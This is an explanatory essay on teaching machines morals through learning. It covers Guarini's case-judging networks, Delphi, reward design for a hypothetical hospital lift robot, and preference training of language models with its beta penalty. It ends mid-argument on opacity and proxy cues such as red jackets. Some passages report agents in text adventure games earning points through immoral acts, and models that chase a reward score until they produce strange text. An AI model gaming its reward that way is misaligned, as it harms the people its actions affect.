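# Teaching machines moral behaviour with reward-trained neural networks, and finding out what they learned

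## What it means to teach a machine morals from the bottom up

Machine ethics is the field of research that tries to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. It deals with what machines themselves do, whereas computer ethics deals with what people do with them. The field developed in the early 2000s between philosophy and engineering, and its goal was practical. *Artificial Morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) described that goal as creating artificial agents that act as if they were moral agents. Engineers can work on this without settling whether such an agent would really be moral, or have a mind at all.

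The same article set out the distinction researchers still use between top-down and bottom-up approaches. As Wallach (2007) explains in *Implementing moral decision making faculties in computers and robots*, designers who work top-down pick an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, the golden rule or Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, and build the machine's control system around it. Designers who work bottom-up set up an environment in which the machine tries out courses of action and receives rewards for the praiseworthy ones. They specify no theory, so any moral standard has to emerge from this process. Wallach's models for the bottom-up approach are evolution, which may have favoured cooperation and fairness, and Aristotle's view that good character comes from practice. Many systems combine the two approaches.

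### What written rules can and cannot do

*Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) illustrates the contrasting top-down approach with a small system that picks the ethically preferred action from a list. It applies the system to a stock puzzle. Hal, a diabetic, has lost his insulin through no fault of his own and urgently needs some to survive. Carla, also diabetic, has insulin in her house, and Hal could take it without her knowledge. The designer lists the values at stake (Hal's life, Carla's life, property) and scores each action on each value as 1 if the action promotes it, −1 if it works against it, and 0 if it does neither. Taking the insulin scores 1, −1 and −1 respectively, while leaving it scores −1, 1 and 1.

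The designer then sorts the values into layers, and a higher layer always takes priority over a lower one. A selfish Hal has only his own life in the top layer, so he takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal has both lives in the top layer. Each action's scores in that layer add up to zero, so property, in the layer below, breaks the tie and he leaves the insulin where it is.

Every step of this procedure is open to inspection, so anyone who disagrees with the verdict can point to the layer that produced it and dispute that layer. But the designer has to do much of the work before the procedure starts. Badea assumes as input that someone has already identified the two actions and three values, and recognised that taking the insulin puts Carla in danger.

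People turned to learning because rules don't handle much of the difficulty well. One problem is conflict. Asimov ranked his laws (do not harm humans, obey them, protect yourself) so that each gave way to the ones before it, but he still wrote many stories about clashes between the laws and between the orders of different humans. Wallach reports Roger Clarke's view that an engineer who read the stories might well conclude that rules are a poor way to design a robot that has to behave morally.

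Rules written in advance also leave gaps. In *Why Machine Ethics?*, Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) complain that the principles philosophers propose often recommend incompatible actions or none at all. Some cannot be computed, because an action's consequences have no natural end at which to stop adding them up. A machine with fixed constraints will behave inoffensively as long as every situation it meets fits the constraints its designers thought of. That may be enough for a simple device in a closed setting, but it is less likely to be enough for a machine that moves among strangers. Allen and colleagues also observe that engineers commonly cannot predict what a complex system will do in a new situation.

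Perception may be the worst of the three problems for a robot. The rule "Help those in urgent need" is easy to write, but to apply it a robot must tell who is in urgent need from a camera image, sometimes in bad light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism*, Aristotle held that no theory can fully cover the particular cases with which ethics is concerned, and that judgement about them depends on perception. Children learn skills such as finding their way around a room very early, and Allen and colleagues note that these skills had given roboticists the most trouble.

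None of this refutes the top-down approach. People with principles also face conflicts and gaps, and a short list of duties may be enough in a narrow domain such as medical ethics. The early writers had doubts about learning too. Allen and colleagues pointed out that moral upbringing is unreliable even for humans, so there was little reason to expect a machine's version to be reliable. Wallach worried that learning was slow and that nobody knew what goal to give a learning system. Faster computers have solved much of the first problem, but the second remains because a designer who declines to write down moral rules must still decide what to reward.

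A system that learns from the bottom up can still produce a result that people can read. Badea's list of bottom-up systems includes GenEth, a program by Michael and Susan Anderson that learns ethical principles from examples, and people can read those principles. What a machine has learned is hard to read when the learner is a neural network.

### Networks that judge

A neural network is a large arithmetical formula with adjustable numbers called weights. It is made of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a simple curved function. The curve lets the network as a whole compute more than a weighted sum. The first layer holds the input (the brightness of each pixel, say, or a code for each word) and the last holds the output. Training changes the weights. For each weight, an algorithm works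 out whether a small increase would make the output better or worse by some measure, then moves the weight a little in the better direction. After many thousands of such steps, the weights contain everything the network has learned, but as numbers rather than written rules such as "killing is wrong".

The simplest way to teach a machine morals from the bottom up is to collect people's verdicts on described acts and train a network to reproduce them. Marcello Guarini of the University of Windsor did this in 2006 with 22 short cases, such as Jack killing Jill to save innocent lives (permissible) or to make money (impermissible). Wallach (2007) reports in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)* that the network did fairly well on 38 further cases, though it could pick up a bias for or against one sex if the training cases for Jack and Jill did not match exactly. It could not give a principle or rationale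 for its verdicts, and Guarini thought a more developed moral agent would need one.

Guarini then built a larger version, the Moral Case Classifier, published in 2013. Its cases, 59 for training and 267 for testing, involve killing or allowing to die, with various motives and consequences. The network has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit, which is trained towards 1 for permissible and −1 for impermissible. It reads a case phrase by phrase, and 24 further units hold a copy of the previous step as working memory. If each of those units feeds every hidden unit, the network has about 800 weights.

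The philosopher Jonathan Dancy, who argues that moral judgement needs no principles at all, had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without them. Guarini disagreed after examining his own network. He plotted the hidden units' values for every case and found that the permissible cases were neatly separated from the impermissible ones along the main direction of variation. He argued that the network's behaviour was best described by contributory standards, which are considerations that always count in the same direction but with varying force. Killing, for example, counts against an act even where self-defence outweighs it. So the network may have learned something like a moral rule, although nobody gave it one. Guarini needed statistical analysis of a 24-dimensional space to make this case, even though his network was tiny by present-day standards.

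Delphi applied the same idea on a much larger scale, fifteen years after the first Jack and Jill network. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) took a language model with about 11 billion weights and trained it on 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements of everyday situations. Delphi classified killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. On unseen examples from the same collection, it gave the correct judgement 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, a general-purpose language model from 2020.

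Here, "correct" means agreeing with the crowd's verdicts. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi describes people's judgements and reproduces some of their biases. The score also covers only questions like those in the collection. In AI Weirdness' *Stealing a giraffe from the zoo*, a critic found the system very easy to break, above all with questions about groups that people treat unfairly online. Other researchers soon built Delphi into larger systems, including one that used its judgements to steer reward-trained agents in text-based games towards social norms.

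That last use moves from judging acts to choosing them. Guarini's network and Delphi judge acts that someone has already put into words. In the sentence "Jack kills Jill in self-defence", the morally relevant features are already picked out and labelled, so the perceptual problem that helped motivate learning has largely been solved before the network starts. The verdict also has no consequences, such as moving a lift or delaying a patient. A machine that acts gets no such description. It has to go from raw input to a choice, and it is usually trained to do so by reward.

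### Networks that act

In an invented example, a hospital robot carries supplies between floors. At each lift, its camera photographs whoever is waiting, and the robot either takes the lift or yields. Allen and colleagues already mentioned robot couriers in hospitals in 2006, and they asked whether a good robot should rush to a stranger's aid if that meant a delay for its owner. The choice at the lift is a lower-stakes version of their question.

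The robot's decision network takes in the pixels and outputs a number between 0 and 1, the probability of yielding. This mapping from situations to probabilities of actions is the robot's *policy*. Before training, the network's weights are random. Suppose the probability is then close to one half, whoever is at the lift. The robot uses this probability to choose at random whether to yield or board. It will therefore sometimes yield and sometimes board in similar scenes, and training depends on comparing the two.

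After each choice, the robot receives a number called a *reward*. For example, the reward could be 1 if the robot yielded to an urgent patient or took a lift that no urgent patient needed, and −1 otherwise. During training, a nurse who knows the patients' condition could enter the reward by hand, though designers can also put moral content into a reward in several other ways.

Often an action has effects that show up only later, so what training tries to raise is the *return*, the total reward over a run of choices. Designers commonly shrink later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

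R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts for 0.81. In the lift example, each scene ends with the choice, so the return equals the reward.

How can one number, received after the fact, adjust thousands or millions of weights? The answer is an identity called the *policy gradient*. Write θ for all the weights together, and π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s. Then

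∇E[R] = E[R · ∇log π(a | s)]

where E means the average over what the robot sees and does, and ∇ means the direction in which to change θ so as to increase what follows it fastest. Read aloud: the way to raise the average reward is to let the robot act, note what it did, find the change in the weights that would have made that action more likely, and move that way in proportion to the reward. If the reward was negative, the move goes the other way and the action becomes less likely.

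The proof starts with the average reward for a given scene, which is the sum over actions of probability times reward, ΣπR. Only the probabilities depend on the weights θ, so the gradient is ΣR∇π. The slope of a logarithm is the slope of the original quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π equals π∇log π. Substituting this gives ΣπR∇log π, which is an average over the actions the robot takes. The same argument works for a run of many choices, using the sum of their log-probabilities. The probabilities of how the hospital responds to each choice do not depend on θ, so they drop out of the gradient, and the robot does not need a model of the hospital.

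Suppose the policy has a single weight θ and the robot yields with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ). At θ = 0 that probability is one half, and the slope of the log-probability is ½ for yielding and −½ for taking the lift. When an urgent patient is waiting, the reward is 1 for yielding and −1 for taking the lift. The update is the reward times the slope, so it is 1 × ½ = ½ if the robot yields and −1 × −½ = ½ if it takes the lift. With a step size of one, θ goes from 0 to 0.5 either way, and the probability of yielding in the next such scene rises from 50% to about 62%. A real network does this for all its weights at once, over many scenes and with much smaller steps.

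Two features of the procedure matter for anyone who wants to call the result moral. The first is that the robot gets very little information. Guarini's network was given the right answer for every training case, but the robot gets only a score for what it did. If it had more than two possible actions, it couldn't work out from a bad score which of the others was right.

The second is that the mathematics contains no line between permissible and impermissible. If 10 is added to every reward at the lift, even blocking an urgent patient earns 9, yet the average direction of the updates stays the same, because the probabilities of all the actions always sum to one and their slopes therefore cancel. Only the differences between rewards affect that direction. A verdict-trained network has an output that stands for "impermissible", whereas the robot has only a tendency to do one thing more often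 than another. Describing that tendency as respect for the sick is a human interpretation.

In every training scene with an urgent patient, the patient lies on a trolley and the escorting staff wear red jackets. The other scenes show visitors, porters and patients on foot, with no trolleys or red jackets. After enough practice, the robot yields to practically every urgent patient and otherwise takes the lift. But the updates strengthened any weight that made yielding more likely, so they could have strengthened one that responds to red cloth just as easily as one that responds to a patient in distress.

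## How reward training is used for moral decisions

The reward in the lift example gave the robot 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one, so delaying a load of clean sheets was penalised as much as keeping an urgent patient out of the lift. Hardly anyone thinks these mistakes are equally bad. A designer who wants the reward to treat them differently has to choose a number for each, and that choice is a moral judgement even if the designer doesn't see it as one.

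### What the number decides

Suppose that taking the lift earns the robot 1, minus 5 if the person waiting is an urgent patient. Yielding earns 0.6 whoever is waiting, because the supplies still arrive, only later. The robot has to choose from a photograph, so it cannot be certain who is urgent. If p is the chance that the person is, taking the lift earns 1 − 5p on average, and yielding is the better choice when

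0.6 > 1 − 5p, that is, when p > 0.08.

Training pushes the robot towards the action with the higher average reward across scenes it can't tell apart, so a well-trained robot yields when the chance of urgency exceeds 8%. This threshold is the reward lost to a delay (1 − 0.6 = 0.4) divided by the penalty, so halving the penalty to 2.5 doubles the threshold to 16%.

If the person is urgent in one scene out of ten, boarding earns an average of 0.5 with a penalty of 5. This is less than yielding earns, so the robot yields. With a penalty of 2.5, boarding earns an average of 0.75, which is more than yielding earns, so the robot boards every time and leaves an urgent patient waiting in one scene out of ten. Two robots with the same camera, network and training scenes can therefore treat sick people differently because their penalties differ.

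The right figure depends on how many needless delays a hospital should accept to spare one urgent patient a wait. Data about lifts can't determine that, and sensible people on the same ward could disagree about it. The reward for yielding matters just as much. If it were 0.9, the threshold would fall to 2%, so how much the designers value punctual supplies also affects how the robot treats patients.

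Views like these can change after training. In *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning of Multi-Agent Ethically-Aligned Behaviours*, Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023) designed learning algorithms for that situation and tested them on simulated agents that share out energy in a small neighbourhood. The moral part of the reward changes, and the agents have to adjust.

One advantage of a hand-chosen reward is that anyone who sees the three numbers can work out the 8% and object. Most of the methods that follow try to spare the designer the choice of numbers, which raises the question of where that choice is made instead.

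### Taking the penalty from human behaviour

Rewards written in advance leave gaps, just as rules do. Someone who builds a shopping robot will think about finding and paying for items, but may forget about lost children and wet floors. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) proposes filling such gaps using records of ordinary human behaviour. Wu and Lin assume that most people behave ethically most of the time, whatever they are doing, so the records used for a shopping robot need not show anyone shopping.

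The method uses the records to estimate how likely people are to take each action in each situation. The agent then trains on its normal task reward plus a correction. If it is more likely than people are to do something that people almost never do, it receives a penalty. If it is less likely than people are to do something that people nearly always do, it receives a bonus for doing it. The size of the correction is a constant multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the gap between two sets of probabilities and is zero when they match.

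In one test, a robot crosses a 10 by 10 grid to fetch milk. Its reward is 20 for reaching the milk and −1 for every other step. Sixteen babies are in the way, five of them crying. Moving onto a crying baby's square comforts it, but moving onto a quiet baby's square hurts it. The task reward does not depend on the babies, and there are 48,620 equally short routes to the milk. Over 1,000 simulated runs, robots with the correction hurt fewer babies and comforted more than robots without it, and they learned a route to the milk about as quickly. They also comforted more babies than the humans in the data, who only responded to babies next to them, while reward training let the robots plan a route.

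But Wu and Lin simulated those humans, using random walks that avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones 95% of the time. In a second test, a car on a busy road must avoid both other cars and injured cats, and sometimes it cannot avoid both. The simulated drivers followed a rule that put the cats first. The trained agent hit far fewer cats with no significant rise in collisions, but it had learned its priorities from a rule that the two researchers wrote and many passengers would dispute.

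The experiments show that moral content can pass from behaviour into a reward, but not that real behaviour contains the right content. Chaput and colleagues point out that people drive too fast and act out of spite. Treating rarity as a sign of wrongness is also a problem. A robot could be penalised for a harmless shortcut that nobody else uses, and if most drivers passed an injured stranger, the method would offer no bonus for stopping. The designer also still has to choose the constant that sets how much a baby counts relative to a step towards the milk.

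### Giving morality its own objective

Another approach is to keep the moral reward separate from the task reward and work out how much weight the moral reward needs. Researchers have studied this with the *public civility game*, in which two agents cross a small grid on their way to work and rubbish blocks one of them. That agent can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but risks hitting the other agent, or carry it to a bin, which takes longer.

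In a version with one learner, the task reward is 20 for arriving and −1 for each earlier step. A moral reward gives 1 for using the bin and −1 for hitting the other agent. Training uses the task reward plus w times the moral reward. If w is small, the best policy is to throw the rubbish without regard for anyone. At a larger w, the best policy never hits the other agent but earns only half the available reward for using the bin. At a still larger w, the best policy is to use the bin as the designers intended.

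The last switch is easy to calculate. With γ at 0.7, the fully civil policy has an average return of 0.59 from the task and 0.24 from the moral reward. The merely harmless policy has 1.43 and 0.12. The civil policy is therefore better when

0.59 + 0.24w > 1.43 + 0.12w,

which means when w is above 7. With the weight just over that point, a standard learning algorithm settled on the civil policy in fewer than 1,500 rounds.

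The game's designers also proved that in any finite environment where a fully ethical policy exists, some weight on the moral reward makes that policy the best one. A less ethical policy can be ahead on the task reward only by a finite amount, while the ethical policy is ahead on the moral reward, so a large enough weight makes up the difference. *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) has since extended the approach to several moral values.

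This is better than guessing a weight, but it works by giving the moral objective absolute priority. In the lift example, if the moral objective is never to block an urgent patient, only a robot that yields at the slightest chance of urgency fully meets it. To make the robot yield at a chance of one in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed 400 (0.4 divided by 0.001), and a robot with that penalty would deliver very little in a busy hospital. The calculation finds the weight that secures a policy the designer has already judged right, so it can't help a designer who is unsure how to balance a small risk to one person against a certain delay for others.

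### Learning the reward from demonstrations

Designers can also have an algorithm infer the moral reward from examples of good conduct instead of writing it themselves. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by finding a reward that would explain the observed behaviour. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) tests it on the arcade game Pac-Man. The player earns 10 points for each dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and loses 1 per step and 500 for dying. After swallowing a special capsule, Pac-Man can eat ghosts for 200 points each. The researchers declared eating ghosts to be wrong, and the agent had to learn this from 100 demonstrations.

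As in Wu and Lin's tests, the demonstrators were artificial. The researchers trained a player with an extra penalty of 1,000 for eating a ghost, then made it move at random 3% of the time to imitate human error. The inference algorithm modelled the demonstrator's reward as a weighted sum of four quantities: dots eaten, games won, ghosts eaten and games lost. It searched for weights under which the best play would produce roughly the same totals as the demonstrations, and it gave eating ghosts a strongly negative weight. An agent trained on the inferred reward ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game and scored about 1,269 points. The maximum score without eating ghosts was 1,370.

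This method reproduced the demonstrator's conduct well but was less good at recovering what the demonstrator valued. In the inferred reward, eating a ghost is about four times as bad as losing the game, while in the reward that had produced the demonstrator it was at most twice as bad. Noothigattu and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they checked the method on ordinary play, with no ban on eating ghosts. The game's rules make a win worth two and a half ghosts, but the inferred weights made a ghost worth two wins. They report that the two rewards nevertheless lead to almost the same best play. A method that uses only conduct as evidence cannot distinguish between values that produce the same conduct.

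In the last step, the researchers combined the ghost-avoiding policy with one that maximised the score, and trained a third component to choose between them at each moment. The designer still had to choose a number, λ, between 0 and 1, which set how much the inferred moral reward counted in that choice. The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or below and almost none when it was above 0.22. With moderate settings, it sensibly learned to use the ghost-avoiding policy only while a ghost was edible. An observer can always see which policy the agent is using.

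This agent's policies used weighted sums of features that the researchers had chosen, not a neural network. One of the four quantities in the inferred reward was the number of ghosts eaten, so the morally relevant feature was already labelled. It is also questionable whether sparing a ghost is moral, since ghosts in Pac-Man don't suffer and the experiment would have run the same way if the researchers had forbidden eating cherries instead. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) treats calling the ghost-avoiding half an "ethical policy" as a temptation.

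Others have nevertheless reused the game under the name "vegan Pac-Man", including a team that tested a supervisor for enforcing norms. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) objects that test environments like this one mirror the assumptions of the methods they are supposed to test. The supervisor team's version suits a method that enforces prohibitions, because every moral obligation in it is a prohibition and the agent never has to go out of its way to help anyone.

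### Letting a classifier veto actions

A network that judges descriptions of actions can also steer a second network that chooses actions, as Delphi did in text-based games. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2021) tested this on 25 text adventure games from the 1980s in *What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?*. In these games, the player reads a description of a scene and types a command, so the action is already text that a classifier can judge.

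The games were a good choice because an agent trained only on their scores is rewarded for some immoral actions. Over six months, a team of students read more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and labelled every morally significant event with a severity from 1 to 3. They then followed expert solutions to the games and found that 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral by these labels.

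In the basic agent, a language model proposed commands and another network estimated each command's Q-value, the total future reward it would bring. The agent favoured commands with high Q-values. To discourage immoral commands, the researchers put the word "I" in front of each command and passed the sentence to a classifier trained on people's moral judgements. If the classifier's score for wrongness was above a threshold, they subtracted 10 from the Q-value, which in practice banned the command. For comparison, they tried lowering the reward by 0.5 after an immoral act, and they repeated both methods with the students' labels in place of the classifier.

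| Method | Immorality per game | Share of available score |
|---|---|---|
| No conscience | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Classifier lowers the reward | 2.15 | 3.68% |
| Classifier bans the command | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Students' labels lower the reward | 1.26 | 3.64% |
| Students' labels ban the command | 0.13 | 3.52% |

Immorality here is the summed severity of the agent's harmful acts towards others. The ban cut it by 39% while barely reducing the agent's points. (The paper's text gives 64%, which does not match its table.) The ban also beat the lowered reward with either source of labels, and the lift arithmetic suggests why. An agent will accept a deduction of 0.5 when the immoral act leads to enough points, but a ban does not allow that trade-off. As Hendrycks and colleagues note, the lowered reward has the advantage of coming after the act, so it can take account of consequences.

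Most of the remaining immoral behaviour came from the classifier's mistakes, since using perfect labels nearly eliminated that behaviour. The classifier was right only 63.4% of the time on a hard set of test questions. It also received only the command, without a description of the scene, so its input was "I take the insulin" whether Hal took his own insulin or Carla's.

The claim that a conscience doesn't lower agents' scores also needs a caveat, because the agents won less than 4% of the available score even with starting points spread through each game. The expert solutions won the full score and accumulated 14.12 points of immorality per game, so making much progress seems to require some bad behaviour. The agents rarely got far enough to have to choose between progress and good behaviour. In 2023 a team that included Hendrycks published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark meant to measure how agents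 trade reward against ethical behaviour.

### What the studies have in common

These experiments are fairly typical of the field. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) searched seven databases for studies published before 4 January 2024 and got 605 hits. It kept 62 papers according to its introduction, but 48 according to its account of the selection. The number of papers rose steadily from 2020 and peaked in 2023.

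Most of the studies put the moral content in the reward or the policy, as Wu and Lin and Noothigattu and colleagues do. The review lists 22 papers that change the reward and 8 that change the policy, including three that change both. All other kinds of change together account for nine entries. Changing the reward is popular because a designer can add a term to it and leave the rest of the system alone.

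Few of the papers state which moral theory they follow, so the reviewers often had to infer it. They classed a study as deontological (concerned with duties and rules) if it encoded rules or norms. If it neither did this nor relied on human judgements, they usually classed it as consequentialist (concerned only with results). These labels are shaky. For example, two papers on the public civility game appear under consequentialism and two more under deontology, although one team wrote all four. Vishwanath and colleagues warn of "anecdotal ethics", meaning methods shaped by the moral sensitivities of their developers.

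Different teams also rarely use the same test. The one family of tests that caught on involves sharing resources fairly among several agents. Elsewhere, researchers mostly invented their own setting and compared their agent with one that had no moral component. Beating such an agent shows that the moral component does something, but not that it works better than another team's. Some tests hardly concern morals, such as one in which a robot chef learns what its owner likes to eat. New benchmarks such as *MoralityGym* (2026) continue to appear, but they only make it easier to compare results across teams if rival teams adopt them.

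### Moral theories as rewards for language models

The agents described so far acted in mazes and games. Developers now also let language models act, and some researchers have tried to give these models a reward explicitly based on a moral theory. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) did this with the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0.

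In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cares only about its own payoff should defect, since defecting earns 4 rather than 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects. A utilitarian reward can add the two players' payoffs together. Cooperating then earns 6 rather than 4 if the other player cooperates, and 4 rather than 2 if the other defects, so it is always better. A deontological reward can ignore payoffs and penalise breaking a duty, such as by defecting against a partner who has just cooperated. With either reward, the designer chooses the moral theory and the player learns how to act through trial and error.

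Tennant and colleagues adjusted a language model's weights with rewards based on both theories. They report that a model which had learned to play selfishly could unlearn the habit, and that some of the moral strategies carried over to other games of the same general type. *MoralReason* (2025) questions how much the second finding proves, because the training was long and the test games resembled the training game. It also criticizes the method for rewarding only the final choice and not the reasoning that led to it.

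The later *Pedagogical Games* bears on the first complaint. It trained a language model only on numerical games, with no moral language, and found up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive settings. This reduction appeared only after training on repeated public goods games, in which a group decides how much to pay into a common pot, and only when the difficulty of the environment suited the model's ability. Training on two-player games of reciprocity, a type that includes the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma, did not produce it. The doubts about the earlier result therefore look reasonable, though the general approach has gained some support.

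### Training on people's preferences

Developers of general-purpose language models mostly base rewards on people's preferences, since no payoff table exists for a question about a dying parent or a request for help with a lie. *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* calls this the prevailing practice, and *Pedagogical Games* describes current methods similarly. This is by far the largest use of reward training for behaviour with moral weight, because the resulting models answer questions from the general public on every subject.

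The best-known version is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. The model writes two answers to the same request, and a person picks the better one. After many such comparisons, developers train a separate reward network to give each answer a score r, so that the scores predict the choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The formula predicts an even split if the scores are equal, and that 73% of people will choose A if A scores 1 point more. The language model then answers new requests, the reward network scores the answers, and training uses the policy gradient or a closely related method to make high-scoring answers more likely. Another method, direct preference optimisation, trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward network.

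The comparisons can also come from a language model. A developer can write down principles, show the model two answers and ask which fits the principles better. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced a method of this kind in 2022 as "constitutional AI". Anyone can read the principles, as with top-down rules, but the trained model does not look up its answers in them. Instead, training has adjusted its weights towards answers that another model preferred.

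Like the lift robot's reward, this procedure contains a number with moral consequences. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original language model, because a model that chases the score without restraint starts to produce strange text. A constant β sets the size of that penalty. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original model's odds of giving A rather than B by

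e^((r_A − r_B)/β).

Suppose 73% of people prefer an answer that says an employee should report a colleague's small fraud at once, and the rest prefer one that says to speak to the colleague first. The two answers' scores then differ by about 1. Suppose also that the original model gave the two answers equally often. With β at 1, the trained model advises reporting 73% of the time, matching people's preferences. With β at 0.1, the odds that it advises reporting become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1, so it almost never gives the minority's answer.

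Real training does not fully reach this ideal, and reward networks make errors. Still, the calculation shows that preference data do not determine how a model should treat questions people disagree about. A developer might have good reasons to choose a low β, such as making the model reliably refuse dangerous requests, but the same β would also apply to the case of the colleague's fraud.

*Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents* notes that preference data are costly and biased in whom they represent, and that the values in them stay implicit. When someone prefers answer A, for example, the record doesn't show whether they chose it because it was kinder, more accurate or just better written. But comparisons cover situations that rewards like Tennant's can't yet handle, and people can often tell which of two answers is better without being able to state a rule.

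A reward network gives critics no explicit exchange rate between values to dispute. In the lift example, anyone could divide 0.4 by 5 to find the rate and object to it. A reward network also has exchange rates, such as between honesty and kindness, but they are spread across its weights, and a critic can only estimate them by scoring one pair of answers after another.

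## Why good behaviour does not show what was learned

The lift robot's near-perfect training record doesn't show whether it responds to urgent patients or to red jackets. People often explain this by calling neural networks black boxes, a complaint that covers several separate problems. *Opacity* means that nobody can read the robot's reasons off its weights. *Underdetermination* means that more than one rule would have earned the same rewards in training. A third problem is that a robot may do the wrong thing in a kind of scene it has never encountered.

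Each of these problems can occur without the others. A robot that had learned only the rule "yield if the picture contains red" would be easy to understand, but the rewards would have fitted a better rule equally well. Training a network on patients in every sort of company might leave no serious ambiguity about which rule the rewards support, yet the network could still be unreadable. A robot with exactly the right rule might fail in a dark corridor because its camera can't make out the patient.

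Passamonti (2024) argues in *Why Machines Can't Be Moral* that nobody can determine how bottom-up systems will behave in unseen situations, because what they learn is inscrutable. That doesn't follow, since a hospital can find out how its robot treats an unescorted patient by sending such a patient to the lift, without examining the network's weights. Opacity is still a problem, as it deprives the hospital of one way of finding out.

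### What makes a network opaque

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2008) gives the usual starting definition of opacity, originally for scientific computing. A process is opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all.

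The lift robot seems to qualify. If its network has a million weights, it does at least a million multiplications for each photograph. A person who checked one multiplication every ten seconds, without stopping, would need almost four months to check a single decision.

But after those four months this person would know every multiplication and still have no idea why the robot yielded. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objects that Humphreys does not make clear which elements are relevant. If they are large chunks of the computation, there are few enough for a scientist to know them all, but if they are single additions, most hardly seem relevant. Beisbart prefers to call a method opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This definition suits neural networks better because it covers the reasons for an outcome and allows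 for degrees. By this measure, Guarini's small network is less opaque than Delphi.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency means knowing which algorithm a program carries out. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries it out, and run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data involved. An engineer with the weights and a photograph can trace every unit's response. The engineer also knows the learning algorithm, which for the robot is the policy gradient, but lacks functional transparency about the rule that the learning algorithm produced.

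Creel sets aside secrecy and users' lack of training as explanations, because the experts who build the systems face this opacity too. She quotes Jenna Burrell, who attributes it to a mismatch between optimisation in a huge number of dimensions and "the demands of human-scale reasoning".

Run transparency matters for the red jackets because it includes the data. Creel's example is software that predicts reoffending from past arrests. If police arrest one racial group more often for the same crimes, the predictions carry that bias, and nobody will find it by reading the algorithm or the code. The jackets don't appear in the robot's code either. But someone looking through the training photographs might notice them, and would then know that the ambiguity exists, but not how training resolved it.

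### One record, many rules

The ambiguity is easiest to see in a robot cut down to two inputs. Let u be 1 if the picture shows an urgent patient and 0 if it doesn't, and let r be 1 if it shows red jackets and 0 if it doesn't. The robot yields with probability 1/(1 + e^−z), where

z = au + br − 4

and a and b are weights that training adjusts. In every training scene u and r are equal, so only the sum a + b affects what the robot does. Here are three robots whose weights add up to 8, with their chances of yielding:

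| Weights | Patient with red-jacketed escort | Patient alone | Red jacket, no patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 8, b = 0 | 98% | 98% | 2% |
| a = 4, b = 4 | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| a = 0, b = 8 | 98% | 2% | 98% |

The top robot follows the rule "yield to urgent patients" and the bottom one follows "yield to red jackets". They behave identically on the training scenes, so they earn the same average reward. Any other two weights that add up to 8 would produce the same behaviour and reward.

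If both weights start at zero, the policy gradient produces the middle of these robots. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its input, and the two inputs are always equal, so a and b grow by the same amount. The resulting robot chooses at random, with even odds, when a patient turns up alone.

If the jackets fill more of the picture, so that r is 2 rather than 1 when they are present, b grows twice as fast as a, and the robot reaches the same 98% with a at 1.6 and b at 3.2. It then yields to an unescorted patient only 8% of the time, but to a red jacket with no patient 92% of the time. The rewards did not favour the jackets; the robot came to rely on them more because they were more conspicuous.

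A feature like this, which merely accompanied the morally relevant feature in training, is a *proxy cue*. A real network is probably more vulnerable to proxy cues than the two-input robot, because none of its inputs represents urgency. It has to learn to detect urgency from pixels, whereas it can detect a patch of red almost directly.

The designers haven't chosen a bad reward here. The nurse scored every training scene correctly and, if present, would give a low score to a robot that blocks an unescorted patient.

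### What a passed test is worth

The case against trusting good behaviour can be set out as an argument:

1. The training record fits several rules.
2. Those rules call for different actions in some cases outside the record.
3. Tests drawn from the same source as the training scenes contain few or none of those cases.
4. So passing such tests does not show which rule the network learned.

Premise 1 is trivially true of any finite record, because we can always invent a rule that fits the record but has a strange exception, such as "yield to urgent patients except on leap days". The argument matters only if training could plausibly have produced the rival rule, and the two-weight robot shows that training could produce one about red jackets.

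Premise 2 would fail in a hospital where urgent patients never travelled alone and nobody else wore red. Both robots would always act alike there, so the difference between them would have no practical effect, but few hospitals meet both conditions.

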